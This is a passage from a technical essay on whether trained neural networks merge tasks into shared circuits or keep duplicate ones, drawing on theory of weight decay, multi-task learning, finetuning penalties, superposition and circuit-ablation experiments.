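Kumar and colleagues' evidence about large models is mostly behavioural. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but failed all three trials with 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace the first, third, fifth and seventh numbers in a list, but not the corresponding words in a sentence. It could also draw a man's hand with an extra thumb, but not an ape's.

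As with sums in words, these failures do not show that the mechanisms are separate. GPT-3 might have had a single adder but read the numbers of animals less reliably. Replacing every other word tends to break a sentence's grammar, so GPT-4o's tendency to write fluent text could have overridden a circuit that selects positions in both tasks. GPT-4 gets the animal sum right. Kumar and colleagues accept that its circuits may have become unified, or that it may just have enough separate ones to cover more cases.

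Kumar and colleagues also cite evidence from inside models. One model trained on the board game Othello relies on many narrow rules, including one that applies only after a move to A4 when B4 and C4 already hold pieces.

Some AI safety researchers go further and describe language models as vast lookup tables of shallow circuits, meaning circuits with few steps. In their view, a model stores an enormous number of these circuits in superposition and quickly selects the ones that suit the current text. The circuits can pass results to one another, so the model can be highly capable without general-purpose search. Supporters point out that models facing a hard problem often try one strategy after another, and less often use the details of a failed attempt to devise the next one.

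The proposed mechanism rests on a comparison between gradient descent and natural selection. A mutation that improves learning in general gives an animal an advantage every time the animal uses it, over a whole lifetime. Gradient descent computes the changes that would most improve predictions on particular examples and averages them. It should therefore accumulate local rules, because it cannot find by chance a change that is second-best for every example now but would be valuable across many situations later.

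Pope points out that the averaging gives more reinforcement to weights that help with many examples, which weakens this argument. The earlier point about greedy learning still stands, since half of a general adder may not improve any answer, while a rule for sums near 90 helps immediately. The argument is therefore stronger about how hard a general circuit is to reach than about how much reinforcement the circuit gets once it works.

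Critics also object that natural selection has mostly produced narrow intelligences, with humans as an exception, so it may not favour generality as strongly as the comparison suggests. They add that short circuits can combine into general reasoning over many tokens, and that attention lets later tokens use the results of earlier internal computations. One critic cited evidence of more elaborate structure in real models. Another participant replied that shallow circuits can generalise too, and that a single layer is enough for modular addition. If so, one shallow adder could serve every task that needs addition. The account's claim that circuits can be combined also implies some reuse. The account predicts short computations, but showing that training makes many copies of the same one would need a separate argument.

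### Where the two cases conflict

Both sides can accept that one general circuit could replace several narrow ones, as in the evolved skull. They disagree about whether ordinary training favours the general circuit and whether training can still reach it after narrow ones have formed. Pope expects narrow circuits to combine. Kumar and colleagues expect narrow circuits to form first and then be hard to combine, although they allow that more data, grokking or a different training method might help.

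A test would start with a network that has two duplicate circuits, where removing either one should stop one task and leave the other intact. Researchers would then continue ordinary training on both tasks, with and without weight decay, and repeat the removals at intervals. If the circuits merge, removing what remains of either one should increasingly damage both tasks, and training a copy of the network on one task alone should begin to improve the other. If training leaves duplicates, each removal should continue to damage only one task, however long training lasts. Researchers would need to check whether training on one task improves the other because removing one of two entangled circuits could also damage both tasks. The network must also be able to hold a shared solution that is just as accurate. Cloned languages meet this condition because they have the same structure and differ only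 in their tokens.

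## The case that reuse depends on how a network is trained

A third view is that training favours shared circuits, but how strongly depends on the size of the initial weights, the order in which the network is trained on its tasks, and how much those tasks have in common. If so, Pope and Kumar could both be right about different networks. Most of the evidence comes from networks small enough to analyse exactly.

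### Lazy and rich training

Researchers distinguish two ways a network can fit its training data. In lazy training, the features in the hidden layers (the layers between input and output) stay close to their random starting point, and the network learns only how to combine them. In rich training, the features change to suit the task. Small initial weights tend to produce rich training, while large ones tend to produce lazy training because the random features are already strong enough to fit the data with little change.

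A network with fixed features gains nothing from training on a second task. Suppose its output for task *k* is the sum of *v*ₖₕ*φ*ₕ(*x*) over all hidden neurons *h*, where the features *φ*ₕ never change. The error on task 1 depends only on the weights *v*₁ₕ and the error on task 2 only on *v*₂ₕ, so data for one task cannot affect what the network learns for the other. Both tasks use the same features, but this isn't reuse in the strict sense, because the network didn't learn those features.

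Heiss, Teichmann and Wutte (2021), in *How Infinitely Wide Neural Networks Can Benefit from Multi-task Learning*, define a model as unable to benefit from several tasks if deleting the data for all but one task leaves its answers on that task unchanged. Some well-known theories of infinitely wide networks describe such models. Heiss and colleagues prove that weight decay restores the benefit even at infinite width, provided that training finds the best possible trade-off between error and weight size.

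### What it costs to reuse a feature

Lippl and Lindsey (2023), in *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning*, calculated how strongly training favours reuse in two kinds of small network. The first is a diagonal linear network, in which each input *x*_d has its own hidden weight *w*_d and output weight *v*_d. The output is the sum of *v*_d*w*_d*x*_d over all inputs, so *v*_d*w*_d is the coefficient of *x*_d. A second set of weights, which the network subtracts, allows negative coefficients. Each input counts as a feature, so the network only has to learn which features to use and how strongly.

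The second kind has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network outputs the sum of *v*ₕ max(0, *w*ₕ·*x*) over its neurons. A feature is the direction of *w*ₕ, which is the input direction the neuron responds to, and its coefficient is *v*ₕ times the length of *w*ₕ.

When data are scarce, many sets of coefficients fit them equally well. Lippl and Lindsey describe the choice between them as a penalty that training minimises. If the network learns two tasks together, with the same hidden weights but separate output weights, the penalty is

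2 Σ √(*a*_d² + *b*_d²),

where *a*_d and *b*_d are the coefficients of feature *d* in the first and second task. Because of the square root, one feature that serves both tasks costs less than a separate feature for each. The formula assumes that training keeps the sum of squared weights as small as possible, which Lippl and Lindsey treat as an approximation to gradient descent from small initial weights.

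A different penalty applies if the network learns the first task completely (pretraining) and then trains on the second (finetuning). With tiny initial weights, and with output weights reset to almost zero between the two stages, the penalty in a diagonal network is

Σ |*a*_d| *q*(2*b*_d/|*a*_d|), where *q*(*z*) = 2 − √(4 + *z*²) + *z* arcsinh(*z*/2).

Suppose the second task needs a feature with a coefficient of 1. The penalty for using that feature is 0.93 if its coefficient after pretraining was 1, 4.2 if it was 0.1, and 8.6 if it was 0.01. Finetuning therefore favours features that the first task already made strong.

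Both penalties also affect how many features the network uses. If the penalty is proportional to a feature's coefficient, it is the same for one coefficient of 2 as for two coefficients of 1, and training tends to settle on a few features. If the penalty is proportional to the square of the coefficient, it is 4 for one coefficient of 2 but only 2 for two coefficients of 1, so training leads the network to use many features with smaller coefficients.

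Lippl and Lindsey measure this with the ℓ-order, the percentage by which the penalty rises when the second-task coefficient rises by 1%. It runs from 1 (few features) to 2 (many). They measure reuse by feature dependence, the percentage by which the penalty changes when the first-task coefficient rises by 1%. This runs from 0 (no reuse) to −1 (strong reuse). They prove that the two numbers add up to 1 when the penalty includes only what the second task adds. In the two formulas above, this is because doubling both coefficients doubles the penalty. A network therefore cannot have the strongest preference for old features and for few features at the same time.

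The formulas give these values when the second-task coefficient is 1:

| First-task coefficient | Pretraining, then finetuning: ℓ-order and feature dependence | Both tasks together: ℓ-order and feature dependence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.89 and −0.89 | 1.71 and −0.71 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 and −0.43 | 1.10 and −0.10 |
| 0.01 | 1.23 and −0.23 | 1.01 and −0.01 |

When the first-task coefficient is 0.1, finetuning still favours old features and also favours using few of them, a combination Lippl and Lindsey call nested feature selection. At this coefficient, joint training has almost lost its preference for old features.

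### Selecting from the features of an earlier task

Nested feature selection should help when the second task needs only some of the features the first used. Lippl and Lindsey tested this in diagonal networks with 1,000 inputs, 40 of them relevant to the first task and some of those 40 relevant to the second. At first, the networks learned the second task hardly any faster when it needed fewer features. After Lippl and Lindsey multiplied the pretrained weights by a factor below 1, the networks learned tasks that needed fewer features from fewer examples. ReLU networks showed the effect without rescaling, although Lippl and Lindsey had noticed this before they derived the penalty that explains it.

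They then pretrained networks on 98 of the 100 categories in CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, and finetuned them to tell the other two apart, choosing the two at random for each run. Shrinking the pretrained weights improved the accuracy of ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier. It also made the network's activations vary along fewer dimensions after finetuning, nearly all of them already present after pretraining, as nested selection predicts. A small vision transformer showed this pattern without rescaling, and its accuracy fell when Lippl and Lindsey scaled its weights either up or down. The theory doesn't predict which scale suits which architecture. Because the measurements are of activations, they are better evidence that the networks kept features than that the networks kept whole circuits.

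The order of training matters more when two tasks need similar but not identical features. In ReLU networks with a similarity of 0.9 between the two tasks' features (1 would mean identical directions), pretraining on the first task improved performance on the second. Learning both together helped only when examples of the second task were scarce. A network that learns both together has to keep both versions of a feature, which it does with separate neurons. Finetuning can instead turn the old version into the new one, but the network then loses the version the first task needs.

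*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) extended the analysis to other initial weights. The sum of the ℓ-order and feature dependence can then take any value between 1 and 2. With very large initial weights the sum is 2, and the network neither reuses pretrained features nor favours a small number of new ones. Small initial weights don't guarantee reuse. If the output weights start much larger than the hidden weights, the hidden features stay comparatively weak throughout pretraining, and resetting the output weights removes most of what the network learned.

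Anguita and colleagues also finetuned ResNet-18 on fifty random splits of CIFAR-100. Larger initial weights throughout the network lowered accuracy after finetuning, and smaller weights in the early layers raised it, though the ranking of individual settings was not always consistent. In their theory, strong reuse is best only when both tasks need the same features. When the tasks share no features, a network does better if pretraining has little influence on it.

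Both analyses reset the output weights before finetuning. In *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks*, Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion (2026) kept the pretrained coefficients instead. In the limit they study, reusing an old feature carries no penalty as long as its coefficient keeps the same sign, while a new feature carries the usual penalty. Suppose that *s* of *d* inputs matter and pretraining missed *m* of those *s*. If the data contain no noise and pretraining picked up no irrelevant inputs or wrong signs, the number of examples needed grows as *s* + *m* log *d*, instead of the usual *s* log *d*. If 40 of a million inputs matter and pretraining missed 10 of the 40, the first expression is about 178 and the second about 553, before constant factors.

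### A race between shared and separate pathways

The penalties describe the solution that training reaches. In *The Neural Race Reduction*, Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022) explain how training gets there as a race between pathways, which are chains of weights from input to output. When several tasks use the same pathway, it receives a gradient from each of them, so it learns faster than a pathway that serves one task. The shared pathway can then remove the error before separate pathways develop.

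In their main example, a network has to convert any of *M* kinds of input into any of *M* kinds of output. This makes *M*² tasks, all of which need the same computation in the middle. If the inputs and outputs were notations for numbers, one task might be to read sums in digits and answer in words. The network is linear except for gates, which switch on the right input and output weights for each task. The middle weights can serve one task, several or all of them.

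Let *P* be the number of tasks that share a set of middle weights. When the network trains on all *M*² tasks, the weights grow according to

*τ* d*B*₁/d*t* = (√*P*/*M*²) *B*₂*B*₁ [*S* − *B*₂*B*₁²*D*]

*τ* d*B*₂/d*t* = (*P*/*M*²) *B*₁² [*S* − *B*₂*B*₁²*D*].

*B*₁ is the strength of the input and output weights, *B*₂ is the strength of the middle weights, and *τ* sets the time scale. *S* measures how strongly inputs and outputs are related in the data, and *D* measures how much the inputs vary. The expression in square brackets is the remaining error. With ten kinds of input and output, each separate pathway has *P* = 1 and a fully shared pathway has *P* = 100. From the same starting strengths, the shared pathway's middle weights grow 100 times as fast as those of a separate pathway, and its input and output weights grow 10 times as fast.

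This resembles Pope's argument about reinforcement, but the advantage compounds. The three attention heads in the earlier example each grew by fixed steps. In a network with several layers, each layer's growth also depends on the strength of the other layers, so strong pathways grow faster than weak ones.

Suppose two tasks each have their own two-layer pathway and can also use a shared one. All three pathways start at a strength of 0.001, and a task is complete when the strengths of its own pathway and the shared one add up to 1. With equal data for both tasks, the shared pathway gets twice the gradient, so by the time each separate pathway has grown 31-fold, the shared one has grown 31², or about 960-fold. Training ends with the shared pathway at about 0.97 and each separate one at 0.03. If all three start at 0.1, they end at 0.73 and 0.27. Small initial weights therefore lead both tasks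 to rely almost entirely on the shared pathway, while larger ones leave working duplicates.

The race can prevent duplicate circuits from forming, but it doesn't remove duplicates that already work, because almost no error is left to drive the race. The theory therefore supports Pope's second premise, that training favours the general circuit, but not the third, that narrow circuits combine into a general one. It is also compatible with Kumar and colleagues' account of how separate arithmetic rules form.

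Saxe and colleagues tested for sharing by training networks on only some combinations of input and output. A network with a shared middle should handle the remaining combinations, because it has learned to process each kind of input and produce each kind of output. In simulations with ten kinds of each, networks performed reliably on unseen combinations once they had trained on each kind of input with about 40% of the kinds of output. The same threshold appeared with 10,000 tasks based on images of handwritten digits and 1,600 based on photographs. Networks with large initial weights learned the training combinations equally well but failed on unseen ones.

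In these experiments, however, the researchers set the gates by hand. An ordinary network also has to learn where to send each input, and Csordás and colleagues suspect that this step prevents reuse. In *Make Haste Slowly*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) studied ordinary ReLU networks, whose neurons learn when to switch on. Each network had to list the properties of an object in one of three contexts. Some properties applied in every context, others in only one. To see what a trained network was doing, Jarvis and colleagues looked for a gated linear network that learned in exactly the same way.

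The matching network had one pathway active in all three contexts and three more that were each active in two. No neuron was active in only one context. The pattern continued with four and five contexts. For *C* contexts, one pathway was active in all of them and *C* others were each active in *C* − 1. For the three-context task with one hidden layer, Jarvis and colleagues prove that this arrangement learns faster than any other available to the network. The arrangement changed little when they added a second hidden layer.

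The network reuses pathways here without forming clean modules. A pathway that is active in two contexts also produces wrong answers, which other pathways cancel. Damaging it would therefore disrupt several contexts, much as in the entanglement that Kumar and colleagues describe, even though the pressure to learn quickly produced the sharing. A test for separate modules for each function could miss this kind of reuse.

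### Learning one task after another

Sharing can make catastrophic forgetting worse when a network learns tasks in sequence. *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference* (Holton, Braun and colleagues, 2025) compared about 300 people with small linear networks. The learners placed six plants on a circle, once for summer and once for winter. A fixed rule linked the two positions, such as "winter is 120° clockwise from summer". They then learned six new plants, for which the rule was either unchanged or shifted by 30° or 180°, before returning to the first six.

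When the second rule was the same or shifted by 30°, the networks represented both sets of plants in the same two dimensions of their activations. This helped them learn the second set, but after the 30° shift they applied the new rule to the old plants. When the rule shifted by 180°, the networks learned the new plants more slowly and represented them in two dimensions at right angles to the first two. They still used the correct rule for the old plants afterwards.

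Returning to the first task tests reuse more directly than comparing activations does. Training on the new plants changed the networks' answers for the old ones, as expected if both depend on the same weights. Entanglement alone could also cause such interference, as in Lehman and Stanley's experiments. But these networks applied the new rule consistently to the old plants rather than just losing accuracy, which suggests that they had a single circuit for the rule.

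People showed a similar pattern, with more interference after the 30° shift than after the 180° shift. After the 30° shift, 47.5% of those who had learned the second rule mostly applied it to the old plants too. This group was better than the rest at working out a winter position they had never been told (an average accuracy of 0.81 against 0.69), but worse at remembering the summer positions, which followed no rule (0.60 against 0.67).

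Holton and colleagues reproduced this difference in networks by changing only the size of the initial weights. Rich networks scored 0.94 on the untaught winter position, while lazy networks scored 0.59. Rich networks always applied the new rule to the old plants, while lazy networks did so with a probability of 0.20. The angle between the dimensions used for the two sets of plants was 0.5° in the rich networks and 75° in the lazy ones. *The effects of task similarity during representation learning* also reports interference in brains and networks when tasks are similar but not identical.

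Whether interference peaks at intermediate task similarity can depend on a network's initial weights. In *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation*, Jarvis, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained networks with two hidden neurons on a task that needed only one. Either one neuron learned the task and left the other free, or both learned redundant versions of it, depending mainly on how unequal the initial output weights were. With a free neuron, forgetting was worst when the next task was moderately similar, whereas networks with two redundant neurons reused both for the next task, and forgetting fell steadily as the tasks became more alike. The initial weights can therefore affect how many copies of a solution a network learns for one task, as well as how much it shares between tasks.

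If these results carry over to larger networks, they imply the following:

- Reuse requires features that change during training, so small initial weights or weight decay should encourage it.
- A shared circuit is more likely to win when the network learns the tasks together from the start and sees many combinations of inputs and outputs.
- Finetuning should reuse pretrained features most when they are strong and the new task needs the same ones.
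- Similar but unequal tasks should lead to separate features if the network learns them together, and to overwriting if it learns them in sequence.
- Separate circuits that already work should remain separate unless weight decay or some other pressure merges them.

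## The cost of a second copy under weight decay and superposition

Weight decay can merge two working circuits only if the penalty is smaller with one copy than with two. Whether it is smaller depends on which inputs and outputs the two tasks share. In a linear network with one hidden layer, we can calculate the difference in penalty exactly.

### Where two tasks meet

Each hidden unit in such a network computes a weighted sum of the inputs and passes it on to one or more outputs. Let *a* be the unit's list of input weights and *b* its list of output weights, with lengths |*a*| and |*b*| (the square root of the sum of squares). If the penalty is half the sum of squared weights, the unit adds ½(|*a*|² + |*b*|²) to it. Doubling *a* and halving *b* leaves the output unchanged, so many settings of the weights produce the same output. Because (|*a*| − |*b*|)² is never negative, the unit's penalty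 is at least |*a*| × |*b*|, and it equals that product when the two lengths are equal. *Deep Learning meets Nonparametric Regression* (2022) traces the use of this inequality in such problems to Srebro and colleagues.

The whole network multiplies its input by a matrix, which stretches certain perpendicular input directions and sends them to perpendicular output directions. The stretch factors are the matrix's singular values. The number of nonzero singular values is the matrix's rank, which is also the smallest number of hidden units that can compute it. The smallest possible penalty is the sum of the singular values. *Representation Costs in Data Science* (Ongie and Parhi, 2026) uses this known result as the starting point for deeper networks.

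Suppose two tasks need the same feature, *w*·*x*, of the same input *x*, and each task has its own output. With a separate hidden unit for each output, each unit adds |*w*| and the penalty is 2|*w*|. A single unit can instead have input weights *cw* and an output weight of 1/*c* to each output, for a penalty of

½(*c*²|*w*|² + 2/*c*²).

The shared unit's penalty is smallest when *c*² = √2/|*w*|, which makes its two terms equal and gives a total of √2|*w*|. This is 29% lower than the 2|*w*| for two separate units. The reduction grows with the number of tasks, because the penalty for *n* outputs is *n*|*w*| with separate units and √*n*|*w*| with a shared one. For 100 outputs, sharing removes 90% of the penalty.

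If the two tasks need perpendicular features, *w* and *u*, sharing does not reduce the weight penalty. The minimum penalty is the sum of the singular values, |*w*| + |*u*|, which two separate units already achieve. Between identical and perpendicular features, the benefit of sharing falls quickly as the features diverge. For two features of length 1 with similarity *s* (the cosine of the angle between them), the minimum is √(1 + *s*) + √(1 − *s*), compared with 2 for separate units. Sharing therefore reduces the penalty by 15% at a similarity of 0.9, but by only 3% at 0.5. The network that reaches this minimum has one unit for the average of the two features and a smaller one for their difference. Both tasks use both units, so removing either unit would damage both.

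Now suppose the tasks apply the same weights *w* to separate inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and write to separate outputs, *w*·*x*₁ and *w*·*x*₂. The matrix from inputs to outputs has rank two and both its singular values are |*w*|, so the minimum penalty is 2|*w*|, the same as for two copies. A linear network cannot share one circuit between these tasks, because with a single hidden unit both outputs would be multiples of the same number, and a change in *x*₁ would alter the output for *x*₂. The sums *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*, for which Csordás and colleagues found separate weights, had this layout. So does a cloned language, because it has no tokens in common with the original.

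Sharing again reduces the penalty if the tasks have separate inputs but write to the same output. One unit can then read both inputs with weights *w*, and the penalty is again √2|*w*|. Sharing therefore reduces the penalty more for a model that answers both "2 + 5" and "two plus five" in digits than for one that answers each sum in its own notation.

### Sharing between separate inputs and outputs

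When two tasks have separate inputs and separate outputs, sharing a circuit requires a common code for the inputs and a way to send the result to the right output. If only one task is active at a time, a network can get the common code by adding *x*₁ and *x*₂, because the inactive task's input is zero. It can then compute the shared result *h* and send it to two ReLU neurons, one for each output. A signal for the second task subtracts a large number from the first neuron's input, which turns that neuron off, and a signal for the first task does the same to the second neuron. If *h* is never negative, each output receives the result only when its own task is active.

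For a single weighted sum, these gates would probably add more to the penalty than a second copy. For a long computation they could add less, because a second copy grows with the computation while the translators and gates stay the same size. The earlier condition on the number of connections then applies to squared weights, so the four translators and their gates must add less to the penalty than a second copy of the circuit. Comparing squared weights can give a different result from counting connections, because a few large weights can add more to the penalty than many small ones, and gates that have to override a strong signal need large weights.

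ReLU networks can learn gates of this kind when they receive a signal for the context. In experiments by Jarvis and colleagues, the same weights in a network with one hidden layer had to control when a neuron switched on and carry information about the object. With a second hidden layer, the networks left every neuron in the first layer on in all contexts and did the gating in the second. But each object had the same input in every context, so the networks did not need a translator. Jarvis and colleagues also trained on the error alone and attribute the sharing to faster learning, so their results show that networks can learn gates, but not that weight decay favours them.

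### Deeper networks

Depth increases the saving when the tasks need exactly the same feature. Ongie and Parhi average the squared weights over layers, which for two layers of weights gives the same penalty as before. For *L* layers, the minimum penalty is the sum of the singular values, each raised to the power 2/*L*. As *L* grows, every non-zero singular value contributes close to 1, however small it is, so the penalty approaches the rank.

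The formula gives these minimum penalties for two tasks with features of length 1. Two separate pathways cost 2 at every depth.

| Layers of weights | Same inputs, same feature | Same inputs, similarity 0.9 | Same inputs, perpendicular features | Separate inputs and outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.69 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.19 | 1.74 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.07 | 1.86 | 2 | 2 |

With ten layers, an exact copy almost doubles the penalty, but sharing saves little when two features are only 90% similar. A deep network under strong weight decay might still use the same feature for both tasks and accept some error, because this removes a singular value. Depth does not favor sharing when the tasks have separate inputs and outputs, since the rank remains two.

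Part of this carries over to ReLU networks. Ongie and Parhi prove that the minimum penalty of an *L*-layer ReLU network also scales as its output to the power 2/*L*. They also show that two such networks can run side by side, with their outputs added at the end, and that the combined penalty is exactly the sum of the two. A second copy therefore never has to add a larger penalty than the first. But extra layers do not always favour neurons that respond to the same direction. *The Role of Linear Layers in Nonlinear Interpolating Networks* (2022) gives an example in which, even with an added linear layer, a solution with aligned ReLU neurons has a higher penalty than another that fits the same data.

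### Neurons that serve several outputs

*Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks* (Shenouda, Parhi and colleagues, 2023) proves a more direct result about duplicates for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. As in the linear case, doubling a neuron's input weights and halving its output weights leaves its effect unchanged. At the minimum of error plus weight decay, each neuron's input and output weights must therefore have equal length. If the input weights are rescaled to length 1, the penalty becomes the sum of the lengths of the neurons' output weights.

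Suppose one neuron sends a weight of 3 to the first output, and another with the same input weights sends a weight of 4 to the second. Their penalties add up to 7. A single neuron that sends both weights has a penalty of √(3² + 4²) = 5. Lippl and Lindsey's penalty for learning two tasks together contains the same square root.

Shenouda and colleagues show that the argument also holds when two neurons' input weights are only nearly equal. Replacing the two neurons with one changes the outputs slightly and may increase the error, but if the weights are close enough, the lower penalty outweighs any increase. How close they must be depends on the data and the strength of weight decay. A network at the minimum therefore cannot contain two neurons that have nearly the same input weights but feed entirely separate outputs.

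Training can also merge two such neurons into one in small steps. If their input weights are identical, the second neuron can gradually take over the first output without changing any answers. In the example above, the penalty falls throughout, from 7 at the start to 5.77 when the second neuron has taken over half of the first output, and to 5 at the end. In this layout, weight decay can therefore merge circuits that already work, as Pope's third premise requires, although weak weight decay does so slowly.

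Shenouda and colleagues trained networks of 150 neurons on 50 examples with two inputs and three outputs. A random network of five neurons had generated the correct answers. After two million steps, the network with weight decay had five active neurons, and all three outputs used all five. A network with a penalty on the absolute values of the weights had 85 active neurons, and one with no penalty had 130. All three outputs depended on the same inputs, so the experiment does not test whether weight decay would merge an adder for digits with an adder for words.

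Some kinds of redundancy also leave the penalty unchanged. If a neuron with an output weight of 5 splits into two neurons with the same input weights and output weights of 2 and 3, and both feed the same output, the total penalty is still 5. Weight decay therefore does not push a network with one hidden layer to remove backup copies of this kind.

Larger networks keep many neurons they don't need. Shenouda and colleagues compressed VGG-19, an image classifier trained with weight decay, by finding a smaller set of neurons that reproduced one layer's outputs. This cut the layer from 512 neurons to 99, while accuracy went from 93.91% to 93.90%. The sum of the network's squared weights fell by only 0.2%, so weight decay had exerted almost no pressure to remove the other 413 neurons. In AlexNet, an older image classifier, the same method cut the last hidden layer from 4,096 neurons to 555 and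 the sum of squares by 16%, so ordinary training had left the penalty well above its minimum. The removed neurons were not necessarily duplicates, because the method adjusts the remaining output weights to compensate for them. Even so, the results are a reason not to assume that trained networks have the structure of the theoretical minimum.

### How superposition makes room for copies

A network might also merge circuits because it has too few neurons to give each circuit its own. Superposition reduces the need to merge by letting circuits share neurons without sharing a computation.

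Superposition relies on the very large number of nearly perpendicular directions in a space with many dimensions. In a layer with *D* neurons, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√*D*, or 0.03 for 1,000 neurons. If ten other features are active at full strength, their overlaps with a given direction have random signs and add up to about √(10/1,000) = 0.1, which is small enough for the layer to distinguish a feature value of 1 from 0. With 500 other active features, the interference would be about 0.7, and the layer would often confuse the two values. Digits and number words are well suited to superposition because a sum usually uses only one of the two notations, so their features are rarely active together.

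Computing with the stored features is harder than storing them. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) considers a network that has to detect every pair of active features. With 1,000 features there are 499,500 pairs, and the obvious design needs a neuron for each. In the paper's design, each neuron reads a random subset of the features and responds when at least two of them are active. The average response of the neurons that read both members of a pair shows whether the pair is active. Other features also trigger some of these neurons, but averaging reduces their effect.

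Errors can grow exponentially if a network repeats such steps, so Hänni and colleagues alternate them with layers that only remove noise. A network with *d* neurons in each layer can then imitate a logic circuit with about *d*^1.5 gates at each step. For 1,000 neurons this is about 32,000 gates, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors that may be large at this size. The proof assumes that features are either on or off and that few are on at once. Hänni and colleagues caution that many features in real networks may not meet these conditions.

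A wide enough layer with random weights provably contains an approximate detector for every pair of features. A new task can use such a detector by learning only output weights, even if another task has already trained a better one. A second copy of a simple computation may therefore need very little training.

*Superposition of many models into one* (Cheung, Terekhov and colleagues, 2019) showed in practice that many networks can be stored in the same parameters and retrieved individually. Each could train for thousands of steps without much effect on the others. Duplicates would behave this way if training on one task left the other unchanged.

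*Circuits in Superposition* extends the mathematics from logic gates to arbitrary small networks. It argues that the number of small networks that fit in a large one depends on the number of parameters in each, not the number of neurons. The post contained errors about how noise builds up over layers, which its 2025 sequel, *Circuits in Superposition 2*, corrects with a new design. If each circuit has *d* neurons per layer, the large network has *D*, and at most *z* circuits are active at once, the number of circuits that fit is roughly

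*T* ≈ *D*²/(*z*²*d*²),

again ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. By contrast, the number of features that a layer can merely store grows exponentially with *D*.

The difference arises because a circuit's weights remain in the network when the circuit is inactive. In the first layer, active circuits leak a small signal into inactive ones that share their neurons. In the next layer, the inactive circuits' weights send some of this signal back to the active ones as noise. From the second layer on, the typical error in an active circuit in layer *l* is about √((*l* − 1)*zTd*²/*D*²). Every stored circuit adds to *T*, so even an unused copy makes the others slightly less accurate.

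### A test with 557 circuits

*Rotations in Superposition* tests the design in a network with 1,000 neurons per layer. Each small circuit has four neurons per layer and rotates a two-dimensional vector by its own fixed angle, but only when an on/off signal is on. If each circuit had its own neurons, 1,000/4 = 250 circuits would fit. The formula *D*²/*d*² suggests an upper limit of 62,500. The researchers set the weights by hand to store 557 circuits, spreading each circuit neuron over six of the network's neurons.

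With one circuit active at a time, the average error stayed below that of a simple guess for four of the five rotations, and all 557 circuits had a lower error than the guess for the first two. With two circuits active, all of them did better than the guess only for the first rotation, and with three active, at least one didn't do better even then. The formula predicts a typical error of about 0.09 in the second layer and 0.19 in the fifth, but the actual error in the fifth layer was larger than 1, the error of a guess. The researchers attribute this to what they call a "seizure", in which noise becomes strong enough to switch on neurons that should be off, which lets through more noise and switches on still more neurons.

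A comment on the post suggests that the theory works when *T*(*d*/*D*)² is below 0.004. For this network, that allows fewer than 250 circuits, no more than would fit without superposition. If the same threshold applies to larger networks, one with 10,000 neurons per layer could hold about 25,000 circuits of this size. That is ten times as many as would fit with separate neurons, but far fewer than the theoretical limit. Layers that only remove noise might allow more circuits, but the test did not include any.

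### Whether cheap storage protects duplicates

Superposition would put little pressure on gradient descent to merge or avoid an extra copy of a circuit until the network was nearly full. In the network with 557 circuits, the formula predicts that one more would increase the typical error by only 0.09%, because the error grows with the square root of the number of circuits, *T*. Duplicating all 557 would increase the error by 41% and could start a seizure much earlier.

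By the formula for *T*, a circuit's share of the capacity is proportional to *d*², so copying a circuit with 40 neurons per layer uses as much capacity as copying 100 circuits with four neurons per layer. A network might therefore have room for many copies of a small lookup but benefit more from sharing a long computation.

Duplicates may also interfere with one another more than unrelated circuits do. The design in *Circuits in Superposition 2* assumes that the weights of different circuits are uncorrelated, but those of duplicates can be nearly identical. *Circuits in Superposition 2* notes that similar circuits can reuse some machinery, but their errors may add up systematically instead of partly cancelling. A hundred independent errors of 0.01 typically add up to about 0.1, whereas a hundred identical errors add up to 1.

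Weight decay, by contrast, penalises a copy just as much in superposition as in separate neurons, at least in this design. If each circuit neuron is spread over six network neurons, a connection with weight *w* becomes 36 connections with weight *w*/6. Their squares sum to 36 × (*w*/6)² = *w*², the same as for the original connection. Superposition therefore saves neurons without reducing the penalty. It doesn't save parameters either, because the circuits together cannot have more parameters than the network that holds them, so Wentworth's argument for compact solutions still applies.

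The pressure to merge is therefore weaker when a second copy takes little capacity to store, but it does not disappear. Its strength depends on where in the network the tasks share features and on how strong weight decay is. Two adders that read the same features of quantity would face steady pressure to merge, while two with separate inputs and outputs would face it only if the translators and gates needed for sharing added less to the weight-decay penalty than a second adder. The calculations cannot determine how strong this pressure is in a language model, so experiments that vary weight decay in such models are important.

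*Rotations in Superposition* suggests that language models may have fewer independent circuits than their abilities imply. A model that has learned that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and that Paris is the capital of France could use the same neurons for both facts, because both lookups return "Paris". The two lookups have separate inputs and a common output, a layout in which sharing lowers the penalty even in a linear network. One of the paper's researchers also reports early results from splitting the weights of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, into simple independent pieces. A layer rarely seemed to contain more pieces than neurons. If this holds up, the model stores far fewer circuits than it theoretically could, so lack of room is unlikely to be the reason it shares them.

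## Whether training finds the shared solution when one exists

Researchers can measure how strongly training favors sharing by giving a network two tasks that one circuit could perform. The cleanest tests use tasks that differ only in their inputs and outputs, so a difference in computation can't explain any duplication.

### Two identical sums

Csordás and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 2020, with the networks that compute *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*. To find the weights behind each sum, they froze the trained network and gave every weight an on/off switch that began with a 90% chance of being on. They then trained the switches on one sum alone, with a penalty that pushed each switch towards off unless its weight was needed for the sum. The weights still on after this training are the circuit for that sum. Reversing every switch gives a network with everything except that circuit,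 and that network still scored 94% on the other sum.

That network passed its input through the layers once. A recurrent network applies the same weights at every step, so it could run one adder twice. Csordás and colleagues tested an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, and in one version showed it the two pairs of numbers one after the other. It still learned two adders. Removing the weights for *a* + *b* cut accuracy on that sum to 4% but left accuracy on *c* + *d* at 96%.

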